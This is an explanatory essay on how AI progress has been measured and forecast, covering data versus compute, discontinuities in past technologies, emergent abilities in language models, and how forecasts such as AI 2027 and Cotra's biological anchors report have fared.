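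Patel and Han tried to measure how much improvements in training text had helped language models. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Making both changes helped as much as an increase of about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

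The newer collections were larger, and their makers had filtered them much more carefully, often with a small neural network trained to recognise useful text. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. They also tested their models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice, so harder tests could give a different balance. Still, their experiment suggests that studies which split progress between compute and algorithms have credited algorithms with much of the progress that came from collecting and cleaning data.

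Missing ideas explain less of the history of neural networks than one might expect. Researchers knew about back-propagation and networks designed for images by the end of the 1980s. In the 2000s many believed that deep networks also had to be trained one layer at a time, but Cireşan and colleagues showed that this was unnecessary for reading digits, and AlexNet did not use it either. For language, however, at least one important idea was missing until the Transformer was introduced in 2017. No one has shown that an LSTM with enough compute would have done as well.

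Neglect made the shortage of ideas worse. LeCun stopped working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002, and he recalls that other researchers mocked the field. If more people had worked on it, some of the improvements in Karpathy's table might have come years earlier. Researchers neglected the field partly because slow machines gave poor results, but also because it was unfashionable.

The kind of computing power mattered as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that some research ideas win because they suit the hardware and software available at the time, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks need a huge number of simple calculations that can be done at the same time, but for decades ordinary processors did calculations mostly one after another. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks because drawing a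 scene in a video game involves similar arithmetic.

In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers trained a network of the same size on three computers with graphics chips. Software also mattered. Cireşan and colleagues explain that, until 2007, programmers could use a graphics chip for other work only by expressing the problem as drawing operations. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) agreed that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced neural network research.

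Hooker's argument supports part of the computing-power case, since it explains why neural networks did badly even when some laboratories had fast machines. It also weakens the conclusion that neural networks were always the best approach. A different method might have done better if the games industry had needed a different chip, though this is hard to test now. Unsuitable hardware is a poor explanation for the failures of symbolic AI, however, since Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation computers were designed for it.

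### A method that faster machines did not rescue

Cyc, Doug Lenat's collection of hand-written everyday facts, is a good test of the idea that any method would have worked with enough computing power. When the project began in 1984, a typical AI computer ran about one million instructions per second. By the time Lenat died in 2023, an ordinary desktop computer was more than 100,000 times faster, and his team was still adding facts by hand.

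Faster machines let Cyc draw conclusions more quickly, which mattered because searching millions of statements is slow. Lenat's team also wrote many special-purpose programs to speed up common kinds of reasoning. But most of the work was people deciding what to write and how to express it, and a faster processor does not help with that. If Cyc had become able to learn by reading, as Lenat hoped, more computing power might have helped a great deal.

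Language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. They are less reliable than a logical system about what follows from a fact, as Lenat pointed out, but they cover far more subjects. More importantly, training a language model with more compute and text gives it more knowledge, while Cyc's method had no comparable way to use either. This case fits well with Sutton's preference for methods that benefit from growing computing power.

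### How far computing power was necessary, and how far it was enough

The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than researchers had in 1998. GPT-3's training took about 230 million times as much compute as a 500-MIPS computer could provide in a month. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that modern methods and data make a training run as small as that computer's less than 100 times more efficient. A researcher in 1998 who knew everything that was known in 2023 would therefore still have needed more than two million times as much compute as the computer could provide in a month. Even a thousand such computers working together perfectly for a year would have fallen short by a factor of about 200, and no AI laboratory had a thousand.

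This calculation covers only known methods, so it can't rule out an undiscovered one that would have produced a capable language model on the machines of 1998. Chess is a reason to take that possibility seriously, since programmers eventually wrote programs that could play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. But chess has fixed rules that fit in a short program, whereas a language model has to learn an enormous number of facts, and no one has found a way to do that with so little compute.

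Computing power alone was not enough, even for neural networks. Karpathy's re-run gained almost nothing from a 3,000-fold increase in speed until he also changed the methods or the data. Other people produced ImageNet's photographs and the text of the web, and faster chips could not have replaced their work. Extra speed helped least with systems like Cyc, whose progress depended on what people could write down.

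A lack of computing power therefore explains some failures better than others. The poor results of neural networks before about 2010 are weak evidence about how well they perform with enough compute and data. Attempts to write out common sense by hand kept failing long after computers became fast, so their failure is still good evidence against that method. None of the experiments shows that more compute would be enough for AGI, since they measure progress on narrower tasks that machines can already do.

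## How unevenly technologies advance, and what gives warning

A field can improve every year and still fail at its main goal until the year it succeeds. Measuring the improvement may show that success is coming, even while a record of whether anyone has reached the goal shows only failures. How much warning the measurements give depends on how the technology advances.

### Four shapes of progress

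In steady growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades. On an S-curve, growth begins the same way but slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. A technology can also improve smoothly but stay useless until it passes a threshold, just as a bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river carries no traffic. In a discontinuity, the measured quantity itself suddenly rises by as much as it would have in many years at the earlier rate.

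Growth at a steady rate can look like failure for most of its course. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and reaches its target in year 20. It stands at about 0.1 percent of the target in year 10 and 0.8 percent in year 13, when seven years remain. An observer in year 13 who extrapolated from the average yearly gain so far would expect to wait another 1,650 years, and one who used only the latest year's gain would expect to wait about 250.

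In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon warned that people are "inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", although science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Their forecasts are therefore usually far too cautious. He added that people miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. His own doubts about machines smarter than people show that someone can expect fast growth and still think such machines are very distant.

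The doubling example works only because we know that the quantity will reach its target. An S-curve that stalls far below the target looks almost the same early on. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation methods, found that S-curves were the growth curves forecasters used most. A common version is

Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt)),

where Y is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, b sets the speed of growth and a sets the starting point. While Y is far below L, it grows by nearly the same percentage each year. The table compares the doubling example with an S-curve that starts in the same place, at first also doubles every year, and has a ceiling at 5 percent of the target.

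| Year | Steady doubling, as a share of the target | S-curve with a 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.096% |
| 13 | 0.78% | 0.68% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 17 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 4.8% |

In year 10 the S-curve is only 2 percent lower, a gap that most measurements would miss. Forecasters can avoid this problem when they know the ceiling. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the total number of cars, and *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) sets it at total electricity consumption. Forecasters who don't know the ceiling have to estimate it from the curve. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023), which fits S-curves to patent counts, warns that such estimates can be very uncertain and unstable when a technology is new.

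Nobody knows how far present methods can go or how far away AGI is, so steady improvement could lead to AGI within a few years or stall before reaching it. Even a stall would not show that AGI is far off, because a new method can restart progress. Expert systems levelled off in the late 1980s, and neural networks later went far beyond them.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research project, looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They looked for data on each and ended up with 38 trends. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the collection is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps because the researchers were trying to find them.

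The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the jump a real departure from it.

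AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) counts 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 exceeded a century, but only 14 of those were robust, and they came from ten events. Grace (2020) described the circumstances of each event in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | Record it broke | What came before |
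|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Seven thousand years of growth from 5 to 13 metres |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | Accelerating growth in warships, and one engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Telegraphs on land and failed attempts to lay a cable |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable, which had worked for about a month |
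| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Possibly feasible earlier, but not worth building |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed and range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | A new theory that long bridges need less stiffening |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | New physics and enormous spending |
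| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | Rockets improving faster than aeroplanes |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | A surprising find in a similar material a year earlier |

Several of these jumps happened when smooth progress passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then became faster, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919, two pilots made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner. This raised the transatlantic speed record by an amount that would have taken centuries at the old rate, but a graph of aircraft range would have shown that a non-stop crossing was getting closer.

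The missile was predictable in the same way. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets gain speed could have forecast that the first one with enough range would break the record by a huge margin.

The superconductor came with much less warning. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. That surprise was the only hint of the larger jump a year later, when a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

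Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, one surprising advance should make people expect more.

Jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. One likely reason is that few people were trying to maximise these features, so one determined builder could go far beyond the record. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds. Measures closer to what people wanted changed more smoothly. For example, penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, partly because treatment was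 already improving quickly.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the ImageNet competition. The AlexNet finding is weak, because the competition had run for only two years before then.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a robust jump worth a century or more of progress. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 20 years is about 2 percent. The true figure for an ordinary technology could be lower, because the researchers looked for jumps, or higher, because old records are too patchy to show some of them. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend.

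This supports sceptics who doubt that a single invention will produce a century's worth of AI progress. But AGI could arrive soon without such a jump if AI keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, or if smooth improvement passes a threshold.

### Forecasting costs from past trends

If most technologies advance without large jumps, their past should be some guide to their future. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how good a guide it is for costs. Their forecasting method averages the yearly change in the logarithm of a technology's cost over the last m years, and assumes that the logarithm will keep changing at that average rate.

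They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the usual yearly change and n is a random shock. A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the price one year, later prices start from the higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong because shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has only estimated μ. Farmer and Lafond showed that the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

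(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front adjusts for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well. With only five years of changes, the typical error (the square root of this formula) grows as follows.

| Years ahead | Typical error, in units of a typical yearly shock |
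|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 |

The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10 percent a year between 1980 and 2013, with typical shocks of about 15 percent. With 33 years of changes, the formula implies that the price ten years later should be about 37 percent of its starting level, give or take a factor of 1.75, or roughly between 21 and 64 percent. We can be fairly confident that the price will fall, but not about how much. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which makes the range wider. They gave only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

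Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend alone would have brought the price to about $0.27 by 2024. The actual price in 2024 was roughly $0.10. Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted that the price would keep falling, but greatly underestimated how far.

To test the method more widely, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at each point in the past and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, milk and DNA sequencing. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as their theory predicted, once they allowed for shocks being related to one another. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts based on how much of a product companies had made were only slightly better than those based on time.

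Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies from a set of 66, dropping 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore show how reliably an improving technology keeps improving, but are little evidence of whether a new one will work. AGI has no price history to extrapolate. Someone can extrapolate the cost of computing, but still needs a separate estimate of how much computing AGI requires.

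### Flight, fission and fusion

Averages over many technologies don't show what to watch in a particular one. For powered flight, a few measurements would have helped a great deal. Many eminent people dismissed it shortly before it succeeded. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one man would require some new metal or new force. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac River, and the New York Times suggested that a working one might take between one million and ten million years.

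Newcomb argued from the effect of size rather than from past failures. He reasoned that as a flying machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than the area of its wings. This is correct, but engines were quickly becoming lighter for the power they produced. Gottlieb Daimler's petrol engine of 1885 weighed about 60 kilograms and produced half a horsepower, or 120 kilograms per horsepower. The engine of the 1901 Mercedes car weighed about 230 kilograms and produced 35 horsepower, or less than 7 kilograms per horsepower. The weight per horsepower had halved about every four years.

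The Wrights wanted an engine of about 8 horsepower that weighed no more than about 80 kilograms, or 10 kilograms per horsepower. Car engines were already light enough for their power in 1901. But Langley's engine was several times lighter for its power than the Wrights', and his aeroplane still crashed twice. An aeroplane needed a light engine, but its pilot also had to be able to control it. The Wrights had solved most of the problem of control with gliders. In 1902 they made hundreds of controlled glides, some of more than 600 feet, and Wilbur Wright described them to a society of engineers in June 1903.

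Anyone who followed both engines and gliders would have had good reason to expect powered flight within a few years. But even the people doing the work could misjudge how close it was. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901, after a disappointing season, that people would not fly for fifty years.

Atomic energy gave much less warning. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His view was reasonable, because atomic nuclei repelled the charged particles that physicists fired at them, and so few particles hit that the experiments used far more energy than they released. Someone tracking the ratio of energy released to energy used would have agreed with him.

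The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, within weeks by most accounts, thought of a way around the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings, the reaction would involve roughly as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

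Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and spent years looking. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his patent on the idea. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. So even the man who had thought of the chain reaction was close to giving up when the missing discovery came.

After that, physicists could track progress by k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a single neutron produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's first large test pile of uranium and graphite, in 1941, had a k of about 0.87, which gives fewer than eight. At 0.99 the total would be 100, and above 1 the reaction sustains itself. Better materials and designs raised k gradually towards this exactly known threshold, and Fermi's team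 in Chicago passed it in December 1942. Only people inside a secret programme could follow this progress.

Fusion shows the risk of relying on such measurements. It releases energy by joining light nuclei, which requires extremely hot gas. At a 1955 conference, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. Researchers measure progress with the "triple product", which multiplies the density of the gas, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat. Over about thirty years, ending in the late 1990s, the best triple product rose roughly ten-thousandfold, doubling every two and a quarter years. A power plant needed a triple product about six times higher. Anyone who extended the trend would have wrongly expected to reach that level in about six years.

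Progress slowed sharply instead. The next step required a much larger machine, ITER, which several governments agreed to build together in France. Its managers now expect it to start running in 2039 on the fuel a power plant would use. In 2022 an American laboratory used lasers to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A power plant would also need walls that survive years of bombardment by neutrons, a way of making its own fuel, and a price customers will pay, none of which the triple product measures.

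Lack of money also delayed fusion. An American plan of 1976 set out several levels of funding and projected that the lowest would never produce a working reactor. Later budgets fell to about that level or below. Like machine translation after 1966, fusion has progressed slowly both because it is hard and because people spent little on it.

In these cases, the useful measurements were those that tracked what still blocked the goal. For flight, the obstacles were engine weight and control, and an outsider could follow progress on both. For fission, no measurement would have helped before 1939, because nobody knew of a reaction that could work. For fusion, the best-known measurement covered only part of what a power plant needs. AI has some of the same difficulty, because compute and test scores are easy to track but may leave out abilities that AGI requires.

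People also remember these cases because they are surprising, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose experts dismissed 200 proposed inventions in 1900 and four of them arrived within ten years. A book of foolish predictions would include all four, and its readers might conclude that experts who dismiss an invention are usually wrong, although these experts were right 98 percent of the time. Memory also distorts the record in the other direction, because people joke about fusion being late but not about technologies that arrived on time. The cases of Kelvin and Rutherford show that a confident dismissal can quickly prove wrong, but not how often this happens.

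### Whether language models gain abilities suddenly

AI researchers disagree about whether AI advances in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the examples of such abilities. If such jumps are real, a model's failure at a task is weak evidence of how the next model will do.

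Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
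|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from guessing to 70 percent accuracy on each digit still gets almost every whole answer wrong. A further improvement about half as large, from 70 to 99 percent, raises its score on whole answers from 3 to 90 percent. Any pass mark can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, on a test that reports only whether the score is above a fixed level. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

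Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent jumps in ability disappeared when they gave partial credit, although they accepted that some might be real. Models can improve a great deal while still scoring near zero, so a list of tasks they fail may make them look further from success than they are.

Even if the scoring method explains the jumps, they still matter. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number can't use one with seven correct digits, so for that person the model goes from useless to useful over a short stretch of progress. The first transatlantic flights followed the same pattern, with smooth improvement passing a threshold. Partial-credit scores give a warning that the pass rate does not, provided that someone is measuring them and knows what level the task requires.

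Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell past a certain point, even with continuous scoring. If they are right, developers could treat a falling loss as a sign that some new ability might be close, but they would learn where the turning point was only after a model had passed it.

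*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that do not depend on a pass mark. As small models trained, several continuous measures of their text, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at about the same time. This is evidence that something inside the models reorganised quickly. It is weaker evidence about large models, and a sudden change during training is different from a sudden difference between a small model and a large one.

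Part of the disagreement is over the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for a sudden jump in a score, and others for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. An ability that is emergent in the second sense can still develop gradually. Lu and colleagues proposed that many supposedly new abilities come from a model's memory, knowledge of language and skill at following examples in a prompt. On this view, larger models seem to gain many separate abilities because they have improved at a few general ones.

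Researchers have also looked for earlier warnings inside models, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such internal signs in its survey of the field. In a 2023 experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. Much later, its score on new sums rose suddenly. The researchers studied the network's connections and found that a general method of addition had been forming gradually before the score changed.

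Like engine weights before 1903, this internal measure improved before any success was visible. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had first worked out how the finished network did addition, and nobody can yet do that for an ability no model has.

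## How optimistic and sceptical forecasts have fared since 2016

Anyone who corrects AI forecasts for past errors should also count recent errors, whether too optimistic or too sceptical. Since 2016, people have forecast the answers to hundreds of precise questions about AI, often with probabilities. These forecasts are much easier to score than the founders' remarks, although most were made only a few years ahead.

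### Tests and surveys

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict how well AI would do a year later on two hard tests. MATH contains problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The contestants were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, reports the results.

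| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had thought a score above 20 percent on MATH was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did, though he believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the actual scores fell close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. These are only two results, but they suggest that an expert can learn from one bad forecast.

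In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants gave to AI achievements that later occurred.

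| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters were both too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability for the whole set about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But one improvement in language models can raise all four scores, so the outcomes were not independent and the experts' real advantage was smaller. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

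The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. People who forecast the near future well did not share any particular view of the long-term risks, so we cannot use these scores to decide whose view of AGI to trust.

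Surveys of AI researchers are harder to interpret. Respondents in 2016 predicted milestones too early about as often as too late. Language and programming advanced faster than they expected, according to Planned Obsolescence, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. Asterisk graded the answers about a year later and found that nine milestones had arrived before the median forecast and none after it. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

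The forecasts were less wrong than this suggests. No median date in the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late when Asterisk graded the answers. Three of the nine milestones reached had already been met before the survey, apparently without respondents noticing. Still, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did. With 32 milestones, even well-judged forecasts should produce about three such surprises, but not eight within a year.

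The surveys also show how much experts rely on naming a comfortable number of years ahead. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if experts had kept to their original dates and the six expected if they had always named the same number of years ahead.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of 111 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 by checking where each true value fell within the forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the ranges, and for the 69 questions as a whole they were.

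The forecasts were less balanced within individual categories. Forecasts of test scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and of the number of new AI papers were too high. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. This may mean that AI improves at tests faster than forecasters expect but affects the world more slowly.

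Prieto had doubts about this reading. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most answers also came in before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasts were not very good in any case. About 70 percent were better than treating every value in the range as equally likely, and the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard.

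### Self-driving cars and Brooks's scorecard

Forecasts of self-driving cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, and at the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise.

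The first working service was not especially late. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Expanding to more streets and cities took much longer, because a car that drives safely in one suburb still has to cope with other weather, road layouts and rare events. Zimmer and Musk were most wrong about how long it would take to get from a first success to widespread use.

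Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who replied to Sutton's essay, published a list of dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has scored it every New Year since. For many events he gave only the earliest year they might happen. He correctly doubted the car companies' promises for the early 2020s. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction. This is generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and large language models are a form of deep learning.

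Brooks was too cautious about some of the same cars. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened a service like this to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff help driverless cars when they get stuck, so he could say that these cars are not fully driverless, though passengers can already buy the kind of ride he described.

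A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can fail only if the event happens sooner, so very late dates are safe for many years. Brooks's list is more useful than most sceptical forecasts because it also includes some deadlines and describes events specific enough for Waymo to prove him wrong.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers by March 2027 and soon takes over most AI research. *AI 2027* did not present this as certain, and some of its writers thought a later date more likely than not. It included many figures so that readers could check the story against events.

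In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that most of the events it had described in words were on schedule, but that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the pace in the story. In the story, for example, AI solves 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025. The best models at that time solved about 75 percent.

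At 65 percent of the pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 become about 35, so the programming milestone would arrive around March 2028. This correction is much smaller than the multiplier of three or four that the old forecasts by Simon and Good suggest. But the project assessed its own forecast, and it could test only the least dramatic part of the scenario. The events that would matter most come later, when AI speeds up its own development.

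### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Like Moravec, Ajeya Cotra tried to predict when AI would arrive by estimating the resources it would need. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

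Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She used several biological reference points, or "anchors", ranging from the computation one brain does to the computation all animals' brains did during evolution, and gave more weight to those she found more plausible. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the compute available. Her forecast is the date when the available compute reaches the requirement.

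If the requirement is 10^G times the compute available at the start, and better algorithms and extra compute together close the gap by a factor of g each year, the wait is

G / log₁₀ g years.

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares Cotra's growth rates with estimates for 2020 to 2025. John Crox, who reviewed a later version of her model, took those estimates from Epoch AI. The first figure below follows from the other two in its column.

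| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Alexander puts the gap at a factor of about a trillion. Growth by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2020 would close it in about 22 years, and growth by a factor of 10.7 a year would close it in about 12. Cotra's median was later than the date of about 2042 implied by the slower rate, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial rise.

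Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The difference between 1.3 and 3.0 looks modest for a single year, but it compounds to a factor of about 150 over six years.

Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. She relied mainly on OpenAI's study of ImageNet, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on transformative AI. But later research found that algorithms improved faster on hard tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Her estimate would have been far too low even without this adjustment, because a halving every 16 months is a factor of only 1.7 a year.

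It is too early to conclude, as Alexander does, that Cotra's final answer was wrong, because a forecast with a median of 2052 cannot be shown wrong in 2026. He compares it with the dates people now find plausible, which could also turn out wrong. He also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of early dates. People can already check Cotra's inputs, one of which was badly wrong. Davidson's later version of the model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer figures.

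### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole method a year after Cotra's report. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote his objection as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and the forecasters who followed him. He said that the date of AGI depends on the compute available, on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. If these are C(t), K(t) and R(K), AGI becomes possible when

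C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can graph only C. Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate R, but Yudkowsky thought the comparison was worthless because brains and machines use computation so differently. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to appear as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

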